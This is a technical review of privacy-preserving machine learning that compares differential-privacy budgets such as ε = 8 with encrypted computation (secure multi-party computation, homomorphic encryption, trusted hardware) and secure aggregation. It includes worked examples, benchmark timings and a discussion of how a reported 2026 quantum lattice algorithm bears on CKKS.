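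In experiments, private training protects well against the reconstruction of whole images. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes gave the attacker every training image except one, then trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the finished model's weights. The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy stopped it, even at budgets loose enough to reduce accuracy only a little. Ziller and colleagues found the same with medical images, where their attack recovered nothing even at ε = 10⁹.

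Resistance to reconstruction is a poor reason to choose ε = 8 over a much larger value, because models trained with budgets too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee pass the same tests. The case for ε = 8 has to rest on protection against attacks that infer whether a person was in the training data or infer a single fact about them, where the amount of noise makes more difference.

### The dispute over large budgets

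Alberto Blanco-Justicia and colleagues make the strongest case against privacy budgets of this size in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*. They argue that differential privacy is meant to guarantee protection before anyone attacks the model, and that researchers have raised ε so far to preserve accuracy that the guarantee no longer holds. Developers then have to test how much protection the added noise gives, and few do. In the paper's experiments, standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, gave a better balance of accuracy, privacy and training time than DP-SGD. An organisation that accepts these conclusions has little reason to use DP-SGD at ε = 8.

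*Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a membership attack that examines a network's internal workings and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

The formal half of the argument is right that (8, 10⁻⁵) alone permits an almost perfect attack, but it is wrong about DP-SGD. The Gaussian limit of 80% follows from the same training run, is also guaranteed in advance, and holds against any attacker with any amount of computing power. Critics can reasonably say that an 80% limit is too high for medical records, but that is a disagreement about how much risk to accept, not about whether a guarantee exists.

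How much protection a defence appears to give in practice depends on how one measures leakage. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that offer no formal guarantee. The original evaluations used weak attacks and averaged leakage over all training examples, which hides the few people who are badly exposed. They also compared the defences with poorly tuned DP-SGD or left DP-SGD out. Attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable examples revealed about ten times the leakage that the earlier evaluations had suggested. None of the five defences did as well as carefully tuned DP-SGD.

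This weakens the case for relying on regularisation, because the same objection applies to any test that reports only average attack success. Regularisation generally discourages a network from memorising, but it doesn't limit how much one unusual example can affect the network. However, Aerni and colleagues tuned their DP-SGD for accuracy, with a privacy budget so large that it gave no meaningful formal guarantee. Their result therefore supports adding noise, but not choosing an epsilon of 8 in particular.

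*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) offers an explanation for why practical attackers do so badly at large budgets. The usual definition of differential privacy assumes the attacker knows every training record except the one in question, so only the noise hides whether that record was used. Real attackers rarely know any of the other records for certain. When a model seems unusually confident about a patient's scan, they cannot tell whether that scan was in the training set or several similar ones were. The paper defines a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, that accounts for this uncertainty. If the dataset has only one record, there are no other records to be uncertain about, and the guarantee is identical to ordinary differential privacy.

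The extra protection depends on what the attacker does not know, which the developer cannot control. A hospital employee may know most of the patients in a study, and someone with a very rare disease has no similar patients to hide among. Ordinary differential privacy was designed to protect people in these cases, but at ε = 8 they get only the protection given by the Gaussian limit.

### Why a reported 8 may be more than 8

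These calculations assume that the stated budget is correct. The most common reason to doubt it is that many programs shuffle the data, while the accountant's formula is meant for independent random draws, known as Poisson sampling. Shuffling uses every example exactly once per pass, so the attacker knows how many steps used an example, which Poisson sampling would hide. Modi and colleagues list the 2022 paper by De and colleagues among those that apply the Poisson formula to shuffled batches.

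In the worst case, the attacker knows which batch held the example in each pass, and E passes give μ = √E/σ. The best CIFAR-10 run made about 655 passes with a noise multiplier of 9.4, so μ would be 2.7 instead of 1.57, and ε would be about 15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Shuffling still hides some information from the attacker, so the true ε is probably lower, but the Poisson formula does not prove that it is 8. Developers can avoid the problem by sampling the way the proof requires, as Modi and colleagues do.

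Reported budgets also usually leave out tuning. If researchers published every model they trained while tuning, the total μ would be the square root of the sum of the squares of each run's μ. Ten runs at ε = 8 would raise μ from 1.67 to 5.3 and ε to about 36. Publishing only the best model reveals much less. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021), Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke show that choosing settings with non-private runs can leak information about individuals, but prove that the added privacy loss is modest under certain conditions, including that every trial run is itself private. Sander and colleagues used almost no noise in their search on ImageNet, so this result would not cover it if the images were sensitive.

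The stated budget can also be correct but apply to a different attack from the one that matters. Most implementations compare a dataset that includes a record with one that leaves it out, which is the right comparison for hiding membership. But an attacker often already knows that a patient took part and wants to learn the diagnosis. The relevant comparison is then between two versions of the same record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so μ can double. If it does, a reported ε of 8 becomes about 19, and the limit on a balanced guess rises from 80% to 95%. *Beyond Membership* (2025) is about this limitation.

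When a person contributes several records, μ grows in proportion to the number of records. For a CheXpert patient with three X-rays, each covered at ε = 8, μ is about 5, and an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most 99.4% of the time. Even under the more favourable Gaussian calculation, such patients therefore have almost no formal protection unless the developer counts all of a person's images as one unit.

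### Reporting more than one number

The 2025 guidance on evaluating differential privacy from NIST, the US standards agency, addresses some of these problems (Special Publication 800-226). According to *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026), NIST warns that a single pair of ε and δ can greatly overstate what an attacker could achieve. NIST also notes that the full trade-off curve, which gives the highest TPR at every FPR, is harder to interpret and compare than a number.

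Comparing (ε, δ) pairs can even put two systems in the wrong order. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). Researchers usually set δ according to dataset size, so ε = 8 on ImageNet is a different guarantee from ε = 8 on CIFAR-10.

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ instead of ε. It is a single number that does not depend on δ, and for DP-SGD it reproduces almost the whole curve. Software can calculate it in seconds from the output of existing privacy accountants. Where the Gaussian fit is poor, they recommend publishing the full curve or the tightest available guarantee. The main obstacle is that regulators and developers have spent years learning to think in terms of ε, and most would not know how to interpret a μ of 1.67.

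Terada and colleagues keep the familiar scale. For a chosen false positive rate, they find the highest TPR that the full guarantee allows, then ask which ε, with δ set to zero, would allow the same. They call the answer the operationally equivalent ε:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{FPR}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}\right\}.$$

The main example is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61. That figure is the sum of the rounded budgets for people and housing units. Combining the two budgets before converting them gives 17.44. The operationally equivalent values are 4.25 at a 1% false positive rate and 2.94 at 5%.

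Applying the formula to a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives the values below.

| False positive rate | Equivalent ε for a stated 8 | Equivalent ε for a stated 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.5 |

A developer could be tempted to quote whichever false positive rate gives the lowest equivalent ε, because 3.2 is easier to defend than a stated 8. Terada and colleagues suggest reporting the range of equivalent ε over a stated interval of false positive rates, which limits that choice. They also caution that matching at one rate does not make the model 3.2-private in general, and that anyone who wants to combine the guarantee with later releases still needs the original parameters. None of these formats corrects a budget that covers the wrong unit or assumes the wrong sampling, so a useful report also has to state what counts as one record,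 how the program formed its batches and whether the figure includes tuning.

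## Computing on encrypted data instead of adding noise

With encrypted computation, a company can train a model or answer queries on data it cannot read. Because no step adds privacy noise, accuracy stays close to that of ordinary computation. The main drawbacks are longer running times and more network traffic. The fastest system of 2026 takes about 22 seconds on eight graphics processors to process a short encrypted prompt with an eight-billion-parameter language model, while one processor takes a few hundredths of a second without encryption. Encrypted training lags further behind and has reached models of about one billion parameters. These techniques hide the data from the machines doing the work, which is called input privacy, but they do not limit what someone can learn about the training examples from the finished model.

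### Splitting numbers between two servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares one form of MPC with alternatives. In this form, the data owner splits every number into two random shares and sends one to each of two servers. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. Real systems use a very large modulus, but 100 is enough for an example.

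Suppose the private values are x = 7 and y = 5. The owner picks 62 at random as server A's share of x and gives server B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Neither server can learn anything about x from its share alone, because that share is equally likely for every possible x. The shares of y are 91 and 14. To add x and y, each server adds its own two shares modulo 100, without exchanging messages with the other. The results are 53 and 59, which sum to 112, or 12 modulo 100.

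Multiplication is harder because the product mixes A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, prepared before the data arrive. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares. Here a = 23, b = 8 and c = 184, which is 84 modulo 100.

| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y = 5 | 91 | 14 |
| x + y = 12 | 53 | 59 |
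| a = 23 | 76 | 47 |
| b = 8 | 39 | 69 |
| c = 84 | 17 | 67 |
| xy = 35 | 13 | 22 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The servers then exchange the results, so both learn d = x − a = 84 and e = y − b = 97. These numbers reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

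$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e .$$

Server A computes 17 + 84 × 39 + 97 × 76 + 84 × 97 = 18,813, which is 13 modulo 100. Server B leaves out the last term and computes 67 + 84 × 69 + 97 × 47 = 10,422, which is 22 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 35.

Each triple can be used only once. If the servers hid two values with the same a, they could subtract the masked numbers and learn the difference between the values. Running a neural network therefore takes an enormous number of triples, which the servers need in advance.

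All of this depends on the servers not colluding, because two servers that pool their shares can read everything. If a third party prepares the triples, it must not collude with either server, since anyone who knows both a and d can compute x. Most fast systems also assume that the parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a system for adapting language models under MPC, makes this assumption for efficiency, because protecting against parties that cheat adds far more overhead. The data owner can avoid trusting two outside servers by acting as one of the two parties, but must stay online and do part of the computation.

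Activation functions, the non-linear steps between a network's layers, take most of the effort. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, and a server cannot tell from its share whether a number is negative. One family of protocols converts the shares into shares of individual bits and compares those, which takes many rounds of messages. Another, function secret sharing, splits the function into two keys that the servers evaluate locally. This needs fewer messages, but the keys are large and can be used only once. In one workload Huang and colleagues tested, the keys took about 150 megabytes per 32-by-32-pixel image.

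### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption (HE) needs only one server and no assumption about collusion. The client encrypts the input, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the client can decrypt the answer. Most systems for neural networks use a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimal numbers. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

$$b = a s + m + e \pmod q,$$

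where m is the message scaled up to a whole number, s is the client's secret key, a is random and e is a small random error. The client recovers m + e by computing b − as. Without the error, an attacker who knew a few messages could find s with school algebra.

The server adds two messages by adding their ciphertexts part by part, and the errors add up too. For multiplication, it uses the expansion

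$$(b-as)(b'-a's)=bb'-(ab'+a'b)\,s+aa's^2 .$$

The server can calculate the three coefficients without knowing s. It then uses a special key from the client to convert the result back to an ordinary pair. The product contains the terms me′ and m′e, so multiplication enlarges errors much more than addition does. For example, at a scale of 1,000, the messages 3 and 5 might carry errors of 2 and −1 and decrypt to 3,002 and 4,999. Their sum is 8,001, or 8.001 after dividing by the scale. Their product is 15,006,998, or about 15.007 after dividing by the scale twice.

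After each multiplication, the server divides by the scale to keep the numbers manageable, which also shrinks the modulus q. When q is too small for another multiplication, the server has to use bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertext by running the decryption procedure under encryption. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores the modulus but adds a little error. In TFHE, a scheme that handles one number at a time, it also clears the accumulated error.

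Bootstrapping takes a lot of computing time. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. One bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia B200 processor. At that rate, the bootstraps would account for about 85 of the calculation's 241 seconds.

CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around within a ciphertext, so it cannot compute an exponential, a division or a comparison directly. Developers replace these functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. CryptoNets, a pioneering system from 2016, simply squared the numbers. Modern systems fit a polynomial to the original function over the range of inputs they expect. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, give a bound for the degree d that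 is sufficient:

$$d \;\ge\; h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}.$$

In this formula, h is half the width of the range, τ is the largest error the developer will tolerate, C is a constant, and s now measures how smooth the function is. Doubling the range can require up to twice the degree, and a higher degree means more multiplications and more bootstraps. This is a problem for language models because a few internal values are far larger than the rest and widen the range for all of them. Fan and colleagues reduce these outliers by rotating the weights, which spreads large values across many coordinates, and by adding a fixed public prefix to the prompt.

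### What the approximations cost in accuracy

Encrypted models usually lose a little accuracy because they use polynomial approximations and store decimals with limited precision. Jayashankar and colleagues ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on encrypted CIFAR-10 images and got 91.4% accuracy, the same as without encryption. BERT-Base, the version of BERT with 110 million parameters, also matched its unencrypted score of 69.3% on a test of textual reasoning. Huang and colleagues cite a loss of 0.2% to 0.4% for another homomorphic version of BERT-Base and a negligible loss for MPC.

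Papers on larger models usually report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Fan and colleagues replaced the non-linear functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials, and perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They then loosened the error tolerance for one activation function by a factor of about 80, which cut its polynomial's average degree per layer from 64 to 23 and left perplexity at 12.79. They tested on only 1,016 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption, so the results don't include errors from encrypted arithmetic.

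A crude approximation can badly degrade a model. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) uses CKKS for most operations and TFHE lookup tables for a few difficult ones. An earlier method with simple tables raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by 30% and that of Qwen2-7B by 266%. Finer tables with interpolation between entries reduced these increases to 1.6% and 0.1%.

Average figures can miss rare failures, because a polynomial may be very inaccurate outside the range it was fitted to. Fan and colleagues found similar ranges in two collections of general English text, except in some layers, and added safety margins and checks. Jayashankar and colleagues list unusual and deliberately hostile inputs as an open problem. A hospital would therefore need to test an encrypted model on its own kind of records, even if the ordinary model works well on them.

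MPC has a similar but milder problem with decimals. The servers store them as scaled whole numbers, and each multiplication doubles the number of decimal places, so the servers must cut off the extra digits without seeing the value. If each server trims its own share, the last digit of the result can be wrong and, very rarely, the error is large. *PriFFT* (2025), a system for encrypted fine-tuning, offers both this shortcut and a more careful method. On its largest task, the shortcut reduced training time from 85 minutes to 40.

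### How long encrypted queries take

Jayashankar and colleagues timed the same tasks with and without homomorphic encryption on a B200 processor.

| Task | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Slowdown | Encrypted, eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, one CIFAR-10 image | 0.002 s | 0.456 s | about 230 times | 0.298 s |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 0.005 s | 28.3 s | about 5,700 times | 8.8 s |
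| Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | 0.02 s | 241 s | about 12,000 times | 43 s |

The slowdown and memory use both grow with the size of the model. The encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes, which Jayashankar and colleagues compressed to just under one terabyte. They consider the delay unsuitable for most interactive services but acceptable for batch work, such as a genetic risk analysis or a search through legal documents.

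Newer software has improved on these times. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 processors. On a single H100 it takes 94.5 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as long as the unencrypted model on the same type of chip.

These times cover only reading the prompt, which produces the first token of the reply. Every further token needs another pass through the model. For Llama-3-8B with 512 tokens of context, Yu and colleagues estimate that such a pass takes 5.2 minutes on an A100 processor and 2.3 hours on an ordinary server processor. At 5.2 minutes per token, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours. Encrypted models of this size are therefore much more practical for classifying a document, where one pass may be enough, than for conversation.

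The speed of MPC depends mainly on the network. The table shows the time in seconds that Huang and colleagues report for one query, including the preparation of triples and keys. The local and long-distance networks both carry one gigabyte per second, but a round trip takes 0.02 milliseconds on the local network and 70 milliseconds on the long-distance one.

| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 | BERT-Base |
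|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with bit conversion, local | 0.074 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| MPC with function secret sharing, local | 0.21 | 15 | 24 |
| MPC with bit conversion, long-distance | 14 | 37 | 187 |
| MPC with function secret sharing, long-distance | 7.1 | 29 | 55 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1.7 | 164 (estimate) | 149 (estimate) |

With bit conversion, BERT-Base took 178 seconds longer over the long-distance network. Since the bandwidth is the same, nearly all of the extra time is spent waiting for messages to travel, equivalent to about 2,500 round trips. Batching spreads this delay over many queries, and in batches of 128 the same protocol averaged about seven seconds per query.

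The local figures are too optimistic because two servers in one building often belong to the same company, so it is hard to trust that they will not collude. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the long-distance network as the realistic case. The homomorphic figures are out of date and now too pessimistic, as You and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 15 seconds on one H100, a faster processor than the A6000 in this comparison. For a single query between distant servers, homomorphic encryption may now be faster.

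Large language models are as slow under MPC as under homomorphic encryption. According to *Comet* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes more than an hour to produce 16 tokens over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection, and communication accounts for over 90% of that time. Developers can shrink the model to suit the protocol. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) presents a network less than a quarter the size of the standard one and reports no loss of accuracy.

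### Encrypted training

Training takes much more computation than answering a query because the servers must also compute gradients and update the weights, thousands of times over. SecureML showed in 2017 that two non-colluding servers could train linear models and small neural networks. Research on homomorphic encryption focused mostly on answering queries, and CryptoNets could classify about 60,000 handwritten digits an hour with 99% accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) still found little work on training networks under encryption, and attributed this to a common belief that it would be far too slow.

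The measurements in *SecP-Tuning* partly support that belief. Under two-party MPC, one step of ordinary fine-tuning for RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, took around 10 minutes on a local network. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take about a week. Computing gradients and updating weights took 73% of the time. The paper also reports 970 gigabytes of traffic per step, but sending that much over the stated connection of 3 gigabits per second would take about 43 minutes. If the figure is in gigabits, the transfer would take about five minutes, which is consistent with a 10-minute step.

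*SecP-Tuning* avoids most of this work by not computing gradients. The model stays fixed, and the data owner searches for a short numerical prompt that makes it perform the new task well. The encrypted part of each attempt only runs the model forwards. The owner scores the output and chooses the next prompt on an ordinary computer. This was about 12 times faster than full fine-tuning and needed about a seventeenth of the traffic, with similar accuracy on five tasks with few training examples. It is less suited to tasks where the model itself has to change a lot.

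*PriFFT* reports much faster training. Fine-tuning BERT-Base on all 67,300 examples of a sentiment dataset took 40 to 85 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for an older protocol. Forty minutes works out to 1.1 seconds per batch of 32 examples, less than Huang and colleagues needed for a single encrypted query to the same model. The two evaluations almost certainly involve different amounts of encrypted work, so the result is better evidence of an improvement over the older protocol than of how long encrypted training generally takes.

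The largest model in this group is Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) keep its original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. Remote machines multiply encrypted data by the original weights, while the data owner directs the training and needs little computing power. The researchers show that training converges with the low-precision numbers the encryption requires, and they separately measure the speed of the encrypted operations. These results make the approach plausible for a model of this size, but only because most of the model stays fixed and public.

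### Trusted hardware

The usual alternative to both methods is trusted hardware, also called confidential computing. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts the data only inside the chip, where the operating system and the server's owner cannot read it. Before sending data, a client can request a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running. The program computes on unencrypted numbers, so it runs at close to normal speed and with the original activation functions. But users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, for example by timing memory accesses or attaching equipment to the memory. For models too large for encrypted computation, trusted hardware is often the only practical way to hide data from the server's owner.

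### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, the problem of finding the secret s from many pairs (a, b) of polynomials. Mathematicians describe such problems using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the polynomials give these lattices extra structure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that uses this structure to solve some versions of the problem much faster than experts had thought possible.

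The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\log n},$$

where n is the degree of the polynomials and k is the number of polynomial components. For the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much worse than older attacks that are already out of reach. CIRG expects the algorithm to improve. Anthropic reported no better attack with conventional computers, although CIRG mentions separate work that slightly speeds up conventional attacks on structured lattices.

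CIRG's assessment does not mention homomorphic encryption, and its reassurance about the standards does not automatically apply there. The speedup grows with n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k, while the CKKS systems described here use a single component with n = 65,536. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that deployed standards are safe partly because their degrees, at most 1,024, are much smaller than the attack requires. That argument applies less to CKKS.

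That does not mean that CKKS is broken. The formula omits constants that largely determine the actual number of operations. Without them, and with k = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it gives 2⁶⁴ operations for n = 256, which is far from CIRG's estimate for the standards. Ryan points out that the sizes of the modulus and the errors also matter. CKKS uses a much larger modulus than the standards do. Cryptographers would have to calculate the number of operations for CKKS separately.

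Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Aaronson added that the running time also grows exponentially with the rank of the lattice, and that the threat to encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this. A high rank offers some protection, but CKKS uses a low rank by design.

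Other forms of encrypted computation depend less on Ring-LWE. TFHE encrypts its numbers with the unstructured version of the problem, for which Anthropic found no better attack, but its bootstrapping still uses polynomials. The shares in MPC are random no matter what computer an attacker has, though some protocols prepare their triples with homomorphic encryption. CKKS would be much less efficient on unstructured lattices, because its polynomials let one ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers.

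For now, an attacker would need both a large quantum computer and a much better algorithm to break the encryption. But a server's operator can keep the ciphertexts and try to decrypt them decades later. The risk is small for last month's shopping records but more serious for a person's genome, which stays sensitive for life and also reveals information about their children.

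## Whether encryption can replace the noise

Training under encryption produces almost the same model as ordinary training, so the finished model can reveal its training examples in the same ways. Encryption can therefore replace the noise only if everyone who sees or queries the model is also allowed to learn about the data behind it. The two methods work better together because encryption reduces the amount of noise needed. When 1,000 participants encrypt their contributions, the total noise can be about 32 times smaller than if each had to add enough noise to hide its own contribution.

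### The argument for encryption

The case for encryption is strongest where no good public model exists. On CIFAR-10, the best differentially private networks trained from scratch at ε = 8 make nearly four times as many errors as ordinary ones, and their formal privacy guarantee is weak. Encrypted computation usually lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. It is slow, but better chips and software keep making it faster, whereas differentially private training will need noise however fast computers become. Someone who accepts these points could reasonably conclude that research money should go to encryption.

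Several papers on encrypted learning make this argument. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) make it most directly in *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Deep Learning with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, citing the 2019 study by Jayaraman and Evans as evidence that differential privacy "can rarely provide satisfactory accuracy-privacy trade-off for practical neural network models". In *POSEIDON*, Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) write that "training robust and accurate models requires high privacy budgets", which leaves the level of protection unclear, so they encrypt the whole training process.

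More recent papers repeat the contrast but are more open about encryption's drawbacks. *SelectiveShield* (2025) says homomorphic encryption "preserves model accuracy but incurs significant computational overhead", while differential privacy is efficient but can make the model worse. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) describes encryption as "retaining full data utility", but finds no existing method that is truly practical for complex deep networks.

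Xu and colleagues support their argument with an experiment in which 50 users trained a small network on CIFAR-10 together, without a central server. The three private methods are earlier systems in which users add noise to what they share.

| Method | Stated ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 65.21% |
| Homomorphic encryption | none | 65.13% |
| LEASGD | 11.23 | 57.61% |
| A(DP)²SGD | 12.13 | 53.44% |
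| DLDP | 9.81 | 50.70% |

Encryption lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, while differential privacy lowered it by 8 to 15 points, even with privacy budgets (ε) of about 10 or more. These results are plausible, but they come from weak models. De and colleagues' differentially private network reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, 16 points above the unprotected network in this study. De and colleagues had all the data in one place, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that the choice of network and training method can matter more than the noise.

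Xu and colleagues also overstate the danger of a privacy budget of 8. In their example, an attacker who has a 0.0001 probability of wrongly reporting that a record is in the training data could have a 0.9999 probability of detecting it when it is there. The second probability can be at most about 0.30, or about 0.02 for a model trained with Gaussian noise.

The more serious problem is that the paper holds only differential privacy to this standard. It rejects ε = 8 because that might allow membership inference, but its encrypted method adds no privacy noise to the model. The method therefore has no finite ε, and its security proof does not limit membership inference against the finished model.

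### What the finished model still reveals

MPC protects the inputs to a computation. As *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) explains, a dishonest participant still learns the output and whatever it can infer from that output and its own data. In training, the output is a model, which may have memorised some of the training examples. Training under MPC produces the same model as training without encryption, which Pentyala, Railsback and colleagues (2022) call both a blessing and a problem in *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation*. The model loses no accuracy, but it also leaks the same kind of information.

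Encryption during training would not stop the membership inference attack that Bertoli used on models trained on soybean genomes, because the attacker does not need to watch the training. The attacker sends a genome to the model, receives a probability for each of four seed colours, and compares these with the true colour to judge whether the model trained on that genome. The attacker also needs some similar genomes and, in this test, the help of one dishonest participant.

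Without differential privacy, this attack was right about twice as often as random assignment. If the participants had trained identical models under MPC and let the same attacker query them, the models would have given the same answers and the attack would have worked equally well. Encryption could have helped, however, by combining the four participants' models before the server saw them. The server could still have tested whether a genome was in the pooled data, but identifying which participant had supplied it would have been much harder.

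Encrypted systems can also reveal information before training ends. In Xu and colleagues' system, each user decrypts the average of its neighbours' weights at every step. Sav and colleagues warn that participants who decrypt the model between steps can learn about other people's data from it. Their system, POSEIDON, avoids this by keeping the weights encrypted during and after training. Each participant holds part of the decryption key, so nobody can read the weights unless all participants cooperate.

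POSEIDON is therefore a better test of whether encryption can replace noise. It hides the weights even from the institutions that trained the model, but someone must be able to read the model's predictions. Sav and colleagues exclude attacks that use those predictions from their security claims. They suggest countering such attacks by limiting the number of queries and adding differentially private noise to the answers, but leave open how large the privacy budget should be.

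*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding noise to a model's answers uses more of the privacy budget with every answer. If each yes-or-no answer has a budget of ε = 0.01, the simplest composition rule gives a total of 10 after 1,000 answers. With so small a budget per answer, randomised response would report the model's true answer only 50.25% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Better accounting would help, but a model trained with DP-SGD avoids the problem because it can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss.

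### Which protection fits which threat

The right protection depends on whom the data owner distrusts and what that party will see.

| Situation | Encryption | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| One owner trains on rented servers and keeps the model | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A user sends a private query to a company's model | Sufficient for the query | Does not hide the query |
| Rival institutions train together and trust each other with the model | Sufficient | Not needed |
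| An organisation trains on its own computers and releases the model or opens it to queries | Does not help | Needed |
| Several institutions or many phones train a model for release | Needed to hide the inputs | Needed to protect the model |

Private queries are the clearest case for encryption. In *Crypto-Nets* (2014), an early proposal for running neural networks on encrypted data, only the data's owner can read the input or the prediction. Differential privacy is poorly suited to this task because a patient who added enough noise to hide a scan from the server would probably also hide the signs of disease. People whose scans are in the training data may still need differential privacy.

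Rival institutions are a harder case because each may be an attacker as well as a victim. If two hospitals train a model together and one finds a memorised record that is not its own, it knows the record came from the other. A contract may be enough if both hospitals are bound by the same confidentiality rules. Two competing banks might want noise as well as a contract, even if they never release the model to anyone else.

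An organisation that already holds all the records and trains on its own machines has no untrusted party to hide them from during training. Encryption would slow training without protecting the people in the data from anyone who later obtains the model. Most of the image experiments at ε = 8 assume this situation, so encryption cannot replace the noise in those experiments.

Neither method addresses some threats. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) notes that differential privacy does not stop someone from copying a model by querying it many times. Neither method hides general facts about a dataset, such as the share of a bank's customers who miss payments. DP-SGD limits the influence of each customer, but the model is still supposed to learn patterns that thousands of customers share. A bank may refuse to take part because it considers those patterns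 a trade secret.

### How encryption reduces the noise

If the server in federated learning can read each update, every participant has to add enough noise to hide its own contribution. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so each participant can add just a share of the noise needed to hide any one contribution.

Random masks are one way to do this. Suppose three phones hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its own number and the other subtracts. The first and second phones choose 30, the first and third choose 41, and the second and third choose 12.

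| Phone | Private number | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 30 + 41 | 75 |
| Second | 7 | 7 − 30 + 12 | 89 |
| Third | 2 | 2 − 41 − 12 | 49 |

The three numbers sent add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the same as 4 + 7 + 2. The server learns the total, but each message on its own looks random. Real protocols must also handle phones that disconnect halfway through, because their masks would otherwise remain in the total.

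Secure aggregation does not limit what the total reveals, so the phones still add noise before masking their numbers. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise that the total needs for the chosen ε. With n participants, each adds noise with variance s²/n. Variances of independent noise add up, so the total has variance s², exactly as if one trusted server had added the noise. If the server can read every update, each participant has to add the full s², and the standard deviation of the total becomes

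$$\sqrt{n s^2}=s\sqrt{n}.$$

With secure aggregation, each of 1,000 participants adds a thousandth of the required noise variance. Without it, each must add the full variance, so the total noise is √1,000, or about 32, times as large. Averaging over more participants reduces independent noise, but a project without secure aggregation would need a million participants to match the accuracy of an average over 1,000 with it.

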